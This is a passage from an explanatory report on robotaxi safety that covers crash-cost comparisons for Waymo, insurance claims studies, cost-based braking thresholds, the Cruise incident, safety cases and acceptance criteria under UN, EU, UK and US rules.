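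A comparison with Waymo has to use the crashes expected of human drivers in the cities where Waymo drives. The next table uses the counts from Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles and the scaled costs of a death ($14.7 million), a serious injury ($2.7 million) and a minor injury ($79,000). It assumes one victim per crash. The estimate of six fatal crashes for human drivers comes from the IIHS rate, and the other human figures come from Waymo's benchmark.

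| Worst injury | Waymo's crashes | Human benchmark | Waymo's cost per million miles | Human cost per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | 6 | $108,000 | $324,000 |
| Serious | 1 | 52 | $10,000 | $511,000 |
| Other | 180 | 966 | $52,000 | $280,000 |
| Total | 183 | 1,024 | $170,000 | $1,115,000 |

Under these assumptions, Waymo's cost is 85% lower than the human total. The human total is about twice the national average, partly because the benchmark counts vehicles instead of crashes, so it counts the full cost of a two-car collision twice. The table therefore gives the cost of crashes a vehicle is involved in, whether or not it caused them. It leaves out crashes without injuries, which cost about $31,000 per million miles nationally in 2019.

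The cost of a serious injury is another weak point. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US regulator for lorries and buses, lists the MAIS grades beside a simpler scale common in police reports. The two scales don't match exactly, and an injury that a police officer considers serious may be moderate (MAIS 2). If all the serious injuries in the table were moderate, the human total would fall to about $720,000 and Waymo's advantage to 78%.

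Waymo's total depends mostly on two deaths. Because there are only two, the 95% interval for the cost of deaths is wide, from $13,000 to $391,000 per million miles. Neither death counts as one that the driving system caused, but the expected cost of such deaths isn't zero. The 3/n upper bound on their rate, 1.1 per 100 million miles, corresponds to $162,000 per million miles, nearly as much as the cost of all the injuries and deaths in Waymo's record.

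### Evidence from liability claims

Insurers measure the harm a driver is responsible for by counting liability claims. When a driver injures someone or damages their property, the victim can claim compensation from the driver's liability insurance. A count of these claims leaves out many crashes that somebody else caused, and it includes some that nobody reported to the police.

*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues) applies this method to 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The study is a collaboration between Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. According to Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), the human baseline comes from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. The intervals in the table don't include any uncertainty in this baseline.

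| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

Di Lillo and colleagues also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have aids such as automatic emergency braking. The reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. This largely answers the objection that Waymo compares well only with older cars that lack such technology.

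The study measures how often people make claims, not how much they receive. Both injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the results, so nobody knew what they would cost or whether Waymo would have to pay. People may also file injury claims long after a crash, and a few late claims would noticeably change a count of two. The previous study, which Waymo (2023) announced after 3.8 million miles, had found no injury claims.

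No larger claims study seems to have followed by mid-2026. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, still starts from the 25.3 million miles and asks what an insurer should charge when a fleet enters a new city. The classical method mixes a city's own record with the average of all cities:

> estimated rate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate, with Z = miles / (miles + K)

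K is larger when chance explains more of the differences between cities. Jang applied this to 648 Waymo crashes reported to NHTSA over about 116 million miles. Phoenix had 2.9 crashes per million miles, compared with an average of 5.6, and its own record received a weight Z of 0.455, which gives an estimate of 4.4. The results imply a K of about 56 million miles, so a city must accumulate that many miles before its own record counts for half of the estimate, and by then the fleet is probably running different software.

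For cities without any record, Jang tried to rely more on data from similar cities, using a neural network to estimate similarity from maps, census data and fatal crashes. This predicted crashes in a left-out city no better than treating all cities as interchangeable. Jang's simulations suggest that detecting an advantage would take about twelve cities.

The forecast for Boston is a median of 1.2 crashes per million miles, with an interval from 0.1 to 8.3. The median is lower than the observed rate in any of the four cities. A likely reason is that, in the model, the most widely used software version has about six times the typical version's crash rate, and the forecast seems to leave this effect out. An insurer who based premiums on 1.2 crashes per million miles could lose a lot of money. The forecast also covers all reported crashes, many of them slight, so an insurer would have to estimate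 how many lead to claims and how large those claims are.

### How costs set the threshold for braking

Costs also affect how a car should act on an uncertain detection. Suppose the perception system gives a probability p that an object in the lane is real. Braking for nothing costs C_false, and failing to brake for a real object costs C_miss. The expected cost of braking is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of driving on is p × C_miss. Braking is cheaper when

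> p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

A pedestrian hit at 50 km/h has an 8.3% chance of dying. With a death valued at $14.7 million, that risk alone makes the collision cost $1.2 million. Suppose that injuries to survivors raise this to $2 million. A needless stop on an empty road costs perhaps $1 in delay and discomfort. If a lorry is close behind, suppose that the stop has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a crash that costs $100,000, which gives an expected cost of $5,000. Hitting an empty cardboard box costs $200.

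| Possible object | Traffic behind | C_false | C_miss | Brake if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | None | $1 | $2 million | 0.00005% |
| Pedestrian | Lorry close behind | $5,000 | $2 million | 0.25% |
| Cardboard box | None | $1 | $200 | 0.5% |
| Cardboard box | Lorry close behind | $5,000 | $200 | 96% |

No single threshold suits all four cases. A detector that reports only objects scoring above a fixed threshold, such as 50%, discards information the planner needs, because even a 1% chance of a pedestrian justifies braking when there is a lorry behind the car.

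The first threshold, 1 in 2 million, is too low to use because developers would need millions of labelled cases to check whether a reported probability that small is correct. The formula also assumes that the car must brake now or never, whereas a real car can look again a tenth of a second later. In the worked example, with a pedestrian 50 metres ahead, waiting for one more image would add almost no harm. C_miss should then be the extra harm from a short delay, which makes the threshold much higher. As the pedestrian gets closer, waiting becomes more harmful and the threshold falls. The car can also brake gently while it gathers more evidence, which does less harm than an emergency stop if the detection turns out to be false.

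Needless braking can still do a lot of harm if it happens often. Suppose a car brakes hard needlessly once every 100 miles, and another vehicle is close behind in 1% of these cases. That makes 100 dangerous stops per million miles. If 1 in 20 leads to a crash that costs $100,000, the total is $500,000 per million miles, about three times the total cost calculated for Waymo. Waymo's smallest improvement over human drivers is in rear-end crashes, which would be consistent with some needless braking, but the crash counts don't record why its cars were braking or whether they were already stopped.

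The operator may bear a different share of each cost. The driver behind is often legally responsible for a rear-end crash, so an operator that counts only the claims against it will underestimate C_false, and its cars will brake too readily. Passenger complaints about unnecessary braking push the operator to make its cars brake less readily. Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking shows what can happen when a company gives false alarms too much weight.

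### One fault in a whole fleet

An expected cost describes a fleet's losses well if they are small, frequent and independent, because the variation then averages out over a year. But every car in a driverless fleet may run the same software, so a single fault can endanger people in every city and stop the whole service at once.

Two hypothetical fleets have the same expected loss of $10 million a year. One averages ten independent crashes a year, each costing $1 million. The other never crashes in ordinary service but has a 1% chance each year of a fault, shared across its vehicles, that costs $1 billion.

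| | Independent crashes | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year without loss | 1 in 22,000 | 99% |
| Value at risk (99%) | $18 million | $0 |
| Conditional value at risk (99%) | $19 million | $1 billion |

Value at risk is the loss that a company will not exceed in 99% of years. For the second fleet this is zero, despite the danger of a shared fault. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 1% of years, so it includes that fault. A company that looks only at the expected loss would set aside the same money for both fleets, although the second could bankrupt it.

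Conditional value at risk depends on events that have rarely or never happened. If the shared fault had a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, the worst 1% of years would consist mostly of years without a loss, and the measure would fall from $1 billion to $100 million. If all driverless operators together had 20 years of service and one such disaster, the estimated probability would be 5% a year, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 28%. An insurer can therefore calculate the measure precisely and still have little idea how much capital it needs.

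The clearest real case is Cruise, which General Motors controlled. In the crash described earlier, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her. She survived with severe injuries. At the scaled value for a critical injury, the average harm would be about $8 million.

Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company then stopped driverless service nationwide, recalled 950 cars and cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors' annual reports list restructuring charges at Cruise of about $0.5 billion for 2023 and $1.1 billion for 2024. The total is about 200 times the estimated harm to the pedestrian. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

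The crash did not cause all of these losses. Cruise had already lost about $1.9 billion in 2022, before interest, tax and special charges. A large part of the charges for 2024 came from giving up the Origin, a robotaxi that had no steering wheel and faced regulatory obstacles. When General Motors ended the funding, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service.

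California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise partly because of its driving software, but it also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise's first accounts of the crash had not made the dragging clear, and NHTSA later fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. The fine was far smaller than the cost of losing the service. A model that calculates the cost of a failure from impact speed and injuries can't predict such a loss, because the loss depends on what the company does afterwards and how much regulators still trust it.

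A recall can cost much less when the company corrects its software remotely, as Waymo did after the school-bus incidents, because it doesn't have to replace parts in thousands of cars. Suspending service while engineers find and test a fix costs more, especially if the first fix doesn't work. Lawsuits can add to the loss for years, and several injured people may sue over the same fault.

### Costs to the operator and to society

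For an operator, the relevant cost includes compensation, insurance premiums, repairs, lost revenue and the value of any permits it loses. For society, it includes all harm to people and property, whoever pays for it. Either cost can be many times the other.

Insurance covers only part of the harm. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that private insurers pay 54% of the economic costs of crashes, victims 23%, governments 9% and others, such as drivers delayed in traffic, about 14%. Economic costs are only a quarter of the total harm, so insurers pay for about 13% of it. Victims may also receive some compensation for pain, but an insurance premium is a poor estimate of the total harm from crashes. Harm that leads to no claim, such as the added risk when a robotaxi delays a fire engine, doesn't affect the premium.

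After the Cruise crash, by contrast, the company lost far more than the cost of the injury. Some of its losses were not losses to society, because when a service closes, passengers can take another taxi and competitors gain the revenue. But if the suspended cars were safer than human drivers, the replacement trips would cause more injuries, which the operator's accounts would not include.

An analyst should therefore calculate the two costs separately. Adding Cruise's restructuring charges to the value of the pedestrian's injuries would greatly overstate the robotaxi's harm to the public, but the company should include those charges in its own estimate, which would otherwise greatly understate its business risk. A regulator that wants to limit harm needs to know the cost to society and to decide whether harm may be traded against benefits at all.

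## How is the evidence combined, and how low must the risk be?

A company has to combine tests, simulations and crash records into one argument that a driverless car is safe enough to release, because no single one of them can show it. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. That decision involves ethics and law as well as engineering, because the people who bear the risk are not always the ones who benefit.

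### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim about the whole vehicle, for example that it poses no unreasonable risk on the streets of Phoenix. Engineers then break this claim down until each part is narrow enough for a test report, a calculation or a crash record to support it.

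The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is often the weakest part. Suppose a detector missed nobody in 300,000 test encounters. The claim that the car will meet similar encounters on the road still needs its own evidence.

A good safety case also records reasons for doubt, which specialists call defeaters. A doubt may concern the claim itself (the car once failed in such a situation), the evidence (some labels are wrong) or the step between them (the test streets were better lit than the real ones). Engineers can respond by collecting more evidence, changing the car or narrowing the claim. If they leave a doubt unresolved, they have to write down why. A safety case that doesn't record and address doubts easily becomes a collection of favourable results, since the people who write it usually want the car to be released.

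The claims have to cover more than collisions. The risk framework in HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) also includes harm to passengers from hard braking, a moving door, a fire or an assault on board.

### UL 4600 and Waymo's release criteria

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 that Koopman helped write, requires developers of autonomous vehicles to produce a safety case. It lists topics and common mistakes that they must consider. It also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are tracked in service and tied to particular claims so that the company notices when a claim is false.

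UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. The developer chooses an acceptable level of risk and argues that the car meets it, and an assessor checks whether that argument is complete and sound. Two companies can therefore both conform to the standard with cars that differ greatly in safety.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's approach, which divides hazards into those that come from the system's architecture, the way the car drives and the way the service is run. Reviewers check whether the argument supports the case's top claim and whether each piece of evidence is reliable.

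A later Waymo paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), sets out criteria for approving a software release, including predicted collision risk, collision-avoidance test results, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often the car impedes traffic. Using several criteria makes sense because the overall crash rate can fall while one kind of behaviour gets worse. But Waymo does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the criteria are or how narrowly a release passed. A company with sensible criteria can still release a fault, as Waymo did with the school-bus software of August 2025.

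### A fragment of a safety case

The table uses invented details to show what part of a safety case might look like. The top claim is that, on city streets at night, the car detects pedestrians in its path early enough to avoid hitting them in all but 1 in 100,000 encounters.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test encounters match those on the road at night | Comparison with three months of fleet recordings | No recordings from winter | Claim limited to April to October |
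| Perception misses at most 1 in 100,000 of these pedestrians | 300,000 labelled encounters without a miss | Labellers may have overlooked people in dark clothing | Open |
| The car brakes in time once it detects someone | Closed-loop simulation and track tests | The simulator models wet brakes poorly | Track tests on a wet road added |
| The results apply to the version being released | Both versions run through the same encounters | The update changed how the car tracks objects | Tracking tests repeated |

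The unresolved doubt is enough to undermine the top claim, because the test doesn't count a miss if the labellers also overlooked the pedestrian. However good the other evidence is, the company can't use the clean test result to support the claim until it has checked the labels, for instance with a thermal camera, and tested the detector on any pedestrians the labellers left out.

The limit of 1 in 100,000 also needs a justification. It must be derived from an acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle, allowing for all the other ways the car can cause harm.

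### Putting a number on confidence

Reviewers usually judge a safety case by reading and discussing it, which makes two cases hard to compare. Researchers have therefore tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in the top claim.

One method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which claims and pieces of evidence depend on which others. Each item has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the items it depends on. Suppose an assessor gives the claim about night-time pedestrians a 50% chance of being true before seeing any evidence. Good results in the labelled test and in simulation are each ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the two results are independent given the claim, together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 100:1, a probability of about 99%.

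But if engineers built the simulated pedestrians from the same labelled recordings, both results may share the same error. In the extreme case, the simulation adds nothing and the odds are only 10:1, which leaves a 9% doubt instead of 1%. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence, but only if its author knows about it, includes it and estimates its strength.

Subjective logic separates doubt caused by contrary evidence from doubt caused by a lack of evidence. It describes an opinion by three numbers that add up to 1:

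> belief + disbelief + uncertainty = 1

In the method of Herd and colleagues, r observations for a claim and s against it give a belief of r/(r + s + 2), a disbelief of s/(r + s + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2). Eight successes without a failure give an expected success rate of 90% with an uncertainty of 0.2. With 899 successes and 99 failures, the expected rate is also 90%, but the uncertainty is only 0.002. A single percentage would not distinguish a car that has hardly been tested from one that is known to fail one time in ten.

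The calculation is straightforward when r and s are counts. In a safety case, though, many inputs are opinions, such as how much an assessor trusts the simulator, and nobody has counted how often such opinions were right. A Bayesian network for a claim that depends on ten yes-or-no items needs 1,024 probabilities, so its author has to guess most of them or simplify the network.

The result can also depend on how finely the author divides the argument. If a claim requires 100 steps to be correct, and each has a 99% chance of being correct, multiplying the probabilities gives 37%. Combining the steps into ten groups and giving each group a 99% chance raises the product to 90% without any new evidence. Both calculations treat the steps as independent. If the 100 steps are instead all correct or all wrong together, the probability is 99%.

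Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, reviewed the proposed methods and constructed cases in which these gave implausible results. They also found little evidence that any of the methods would be trustworthy in practice, because proponents had mostly illustrated them with examples instead of testing them.

Even a well-founded confidence figure is not a failure rate, because a small chance that the system is very unsafe can account for most of the expected failures, as in Strigini's airliner example. Confidence calculations are more useful for finding which doubt matters most. If the result hardly changes when the assessor varies their trust in the simulator but falls sharply when they question the labels, the company should check the labels first.

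### Five ways to set the limit

An acceptance criterion determines what the top claim of the safety case has to be. The main candidates ask different questions.

| Criterion | What the company has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average driver | The car causes less harm per mile than human drivers do | The average includes drunk and distracted drivers |
| At least as good as a competent and careful driver | The car is as safe as a sober, attentive person who follows the rules | No statistics identify such drivers |
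| Fixed rate per hour | Deaths per hour of operation stay below a set number | The rate per mile depends on speed |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Further safety measures would cost far too much for what they achieve | "Far too much" is a judgement |
| No group made worse off | Risk does not rise for pedestrians, cyclists or any other group | Small groups have few deaths to count |

The British and Scottish law commissions consulted on three possible standards, including the first two in the table. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), all respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. In a later consultation, 56% supported the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it. Participants in public workshops accepted that standard more readily once they understood that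 it was stricter than the average.

To apply this standard to crashes, a company needs to describe how a careful driver would react. Waymo models an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. In a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes, the modeled driver would have avoided 62.5% and Waymo's system 75%. Like Waymo's other simulation of fatal crashes, this one starts from human mistakes, so it can't reveal mistakes the software itself might make.

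"As low as reasonably practicable" comes from British safety law. It requires a company to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose an extra sensor prevents one death per billion miles and a car drives 300,000 miles in its life. The sensor prevents 0.0003 deaths per car, a benefit worth about $4,300 at the current US value of a statistical life. If the sensor costs $3,000, the company has to fit it. If it costs $30,000, about seven times the benefit, the company can argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate. The principle doesn't set a fixed multiple for deciding this.

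The last criterion requires a list of groups. In May 2026, UN vehicle experts discussed a proposal to count animals as road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

### One car and several verdicts

Suppose the true death rates for an automated car and for human drivers on the same roads are known. The numbers are invented.

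| Deaths per billion miles | Human drivers | Automated car |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 7 | 2 |
| Pedestrians | 2 | 3 |
| Cyclists | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |

The car causes 40% fewer deaths than the average driver, so it easily passes the first criterion. But it causes 50% more pedestrian deaths, so it fails the criterion that no group may be worse off. The results differ because only the first criterion allows a gain for people in cars to offset a loss to pedestrians, who did not choose to use the service.

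The car could fail other criteria. If careless drivers account for 10% of human miles but half of the deaths, careful drivers cause 5 deaths in 900 million miles, or 5.6 per billion, which is slightly better than the automated car's 6 per billion. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would allow 4 deaths per billion miles at an average speed of 25 mph, so the car would fail that too. At 15 mph the same limit would allow 6.7, so a car with the same death rate per mile would pass.

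In practice, nobody knows the true rates, and some criteria need more evidence than others. An 80% chance of detecting the increase from 2 to 3 pedestrian deaths per billion miles, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would require about 14 billion miles of driving. A company could therefore show that its car saves lives overall long before anyone could show that it kills more pedestrians. Regulators who want to protect particular groups will have to rely on injuries, near misses and tests of behaviour, each of which has weaknesses as evidence about deaths.

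### The United Nations rules

The global rules that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted on 24 June 2026 consist of two complementary texts with different legal effects.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement. Countries that apply a regulation under it approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale and recognise each other's approvals. Members include the EU countries, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, Canada or China. According to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the Secretary-General received the draft regulation on 28 July. It will be adopted and enter into force on the same day unless more than one fifth of the member countries object within six months of the notification. That period ends in late January 2027, and until then No. 185 is legally still a draft. UN News had reported that the rules should enter into force in roughly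 a month, but that can't be right for this regulation.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 was made under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. The regulation does not bind companies in a country until that country has put it into its own law. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says Canada still has to do this. China is preparing national rules based on the regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

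Under both texts, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a safety case, credible test methods and a system for monitoring its cars in service. Bennett Jones adds that the car may not rely on software that modifies itself while in use. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative explained that the rules depend more on these processes than on strict tests with pass marks. This suits learned perception, since a fixed list of tests covers only a few of the situations a car will meet. The quality of an approval therefore depends heavily on the people who assess the safety case.

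The regulation requires a level of safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human ...", but it treats this as a general concept and sets no crash rate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance would leave manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept and would not presume that any approach is better than another. One manufacturer could compare its car with a model of a careful driver while another shows that its car behaves as a careful driver should, and the results might be impossible to compare.

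UN experts are already preparing amendments, with draft proposals due by January 2029. Documents summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) show that much is unsettled. The United Kingdom has listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision. Japan wants to examine whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, because their decisions are hard to reproduce and trace to a cause. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through audits of how a company manages its data, models and changes, so that each model update would not need a new approval. Updates would be quicker, but regulators would rely even more on the company's own evidence that the new version is no worse.

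### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's binding rules for fully automated vehicles, Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account crash data and the performance of carefully driven vehicles. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure for putting such systems on the market, not a legal limit. A manufacturer may use other measures if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport services.

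Under the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to show a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. At 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, almost three times Waymo's total to June 2026. Manufacturers could not demonstrate this rate by driving before release, so they have to argue for it with other evidence.

The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), has been in force since March 2026. It removed the limits on the number of vehicles for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

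In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the aims that authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use must make the roads safer overall. The government must publish a statement of safety principles to guide its decisions on which vehicles to authorise. In June 2026, the Department for Transport began consulting on a draft with ten principles.

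The draft sets the standard at the minimum the Act allows, equivalent to careful and competent drivers. The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, because small British trials will not produce enough data to test one, police records are unreliable in some regions, and crash figures become available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. Instead, the draft describes behaviour, including responding to hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the weather.

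The department expects that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. This may not hold for learned perception. A car that overlooks 1 pedestrian in 10,000 has a 99% chance of passing 100 test encounters in a row, and would look careful and competent in doing so. The tests can reveal a car that routinely drives badly, but the other evidence has to cover rare failures.

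The draft also requires any human data used for comparison to represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's comparisons with the general driving population would not meet this condition, although the department cites them as evidence that automated vehicles can outperform average drivers. On fairness, the draft says vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is weaker than a rule that no group may be worse off, because it allows an increase that somebody considers proportionate. It is unclear whether the car in the invented example would pass.

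### The United States

The United States has no federal safety standard for how well an ADS must drive. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the existing standards, which cover parts such as brakes and lights, and they need no federal approval of the driving software. If a defect creates an unreasonable risk after release, NHTSA can require a recall. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, so California could bar Waymo from its freeways.

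On 10 March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for ADS. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), these requirements are expected to lead to one or more federal standards. By law, such a standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, with objective test procedures. A safety case is poorly suited to such a standard because assessing one takes judgement. The agency could set objective tests for particular abilities, such as stopping for a pedestrian, but those would again provide little evidence about rare failures.

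Other changes would remove obstacles for cars without a steering wheel. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports eight planned rules that would adapt ten existing standards. For example, NHTSA has proposed to exempt cars without manual controls from the rules on windscreen wipers. Until such changes take effect, a manufacturer can apply for an exemption. One legal ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that meet every standard. This is close to an acceptance criterion, but it applies only to vehicles that need an exemption.

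NHTSA voted for the Global Technical Regulation, but the vote does not make it American law. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, and the update may cover safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs lists 31 July 2027 as the end of the comment period, so a final version is some way off.

Congress has yet to settle the matter. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, written after NHTSA's announcements of 30 July 2026, lists safety standards, the effect on jobs and states' power to make their own rules among the open questions. In a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), the Transportation Secretary asked for mandatory safety management systems and data sharing, higher limits on deployment, and a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. A mandatory safety management system would bring American law closer to the UN rules but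 would not by itself determine how safe a car has to be.

### Does waiting cost lives?

A strict criterion delays release, and people continue to die in crashes that automated cars might have prevented. In the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They simulated many possible futures with different rates of adoption and improvement. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures over the short term and in all of them over the long term. In many, the long-term difference was more than half a million lives.

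Early release does well because the first cars already save some lives and because driving on public roads helps developers improve them sooner. To separate the two effects, suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year on the roads that automated cars could take over. Suppose also that cars released now would be 90% safer than human drivers after five years. Waiting to release them until they are 90% safer would also take five years, or seven if the developers need experience from public roads.

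| Lives saved by releasing now instead of waiting | First cars 10% safer | First cars 20% more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Road experience speeds up improvement by two years | 2,300 | 800 |
| Road experience makes no difference | 500 | −1,000 |

If road experience helps this much, early release would save lives overall, even if the first cars are more dangerous than human drivers. But 1,000 more people would die in the first five years so that 1,800 others could be saved in the next two.

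Koopman objects to this kind of argument, including in his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), because the future benefit is uncertain while the risk to people on the road is immediate. A company that says its car will save lives is making a forecast in which it has a financial interest. He also argues that fewer deaths overall do not justify shifting risk onto pedestrians or other vulnerable people, or excuse a car that drives negligently in a particular case.

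The statistics support his first point. Kalra and Groves assume that the first cars are 10% safer, but demonstrating a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles by the method behind the RAND mileage figures, so nobody could know before release which column of the table applies. Early release can also delay the benefits if it goes wrong, as it did at Cruise.

Delaying automated driving also harms people, and the British government accepts a version of the argument for early release. The Department for Transport decided against setting the standard above careful and competent driving, partly because it expected stricter requirements to postpone deployment and its safety benefits.

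The strength of the argument depends on the operator. Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes is good evidence that removing its cars from the city streets where they already drive would lead to more injuries. That record does not justify releasing another company's car, or letting Waymo's own cars onto freeways, where the comparison has not been made. A regulator can let a newcomer start with a small fleet and expand it in stages, as Bishop and colleagues propose, but this slows the learning that makes early release attractive.
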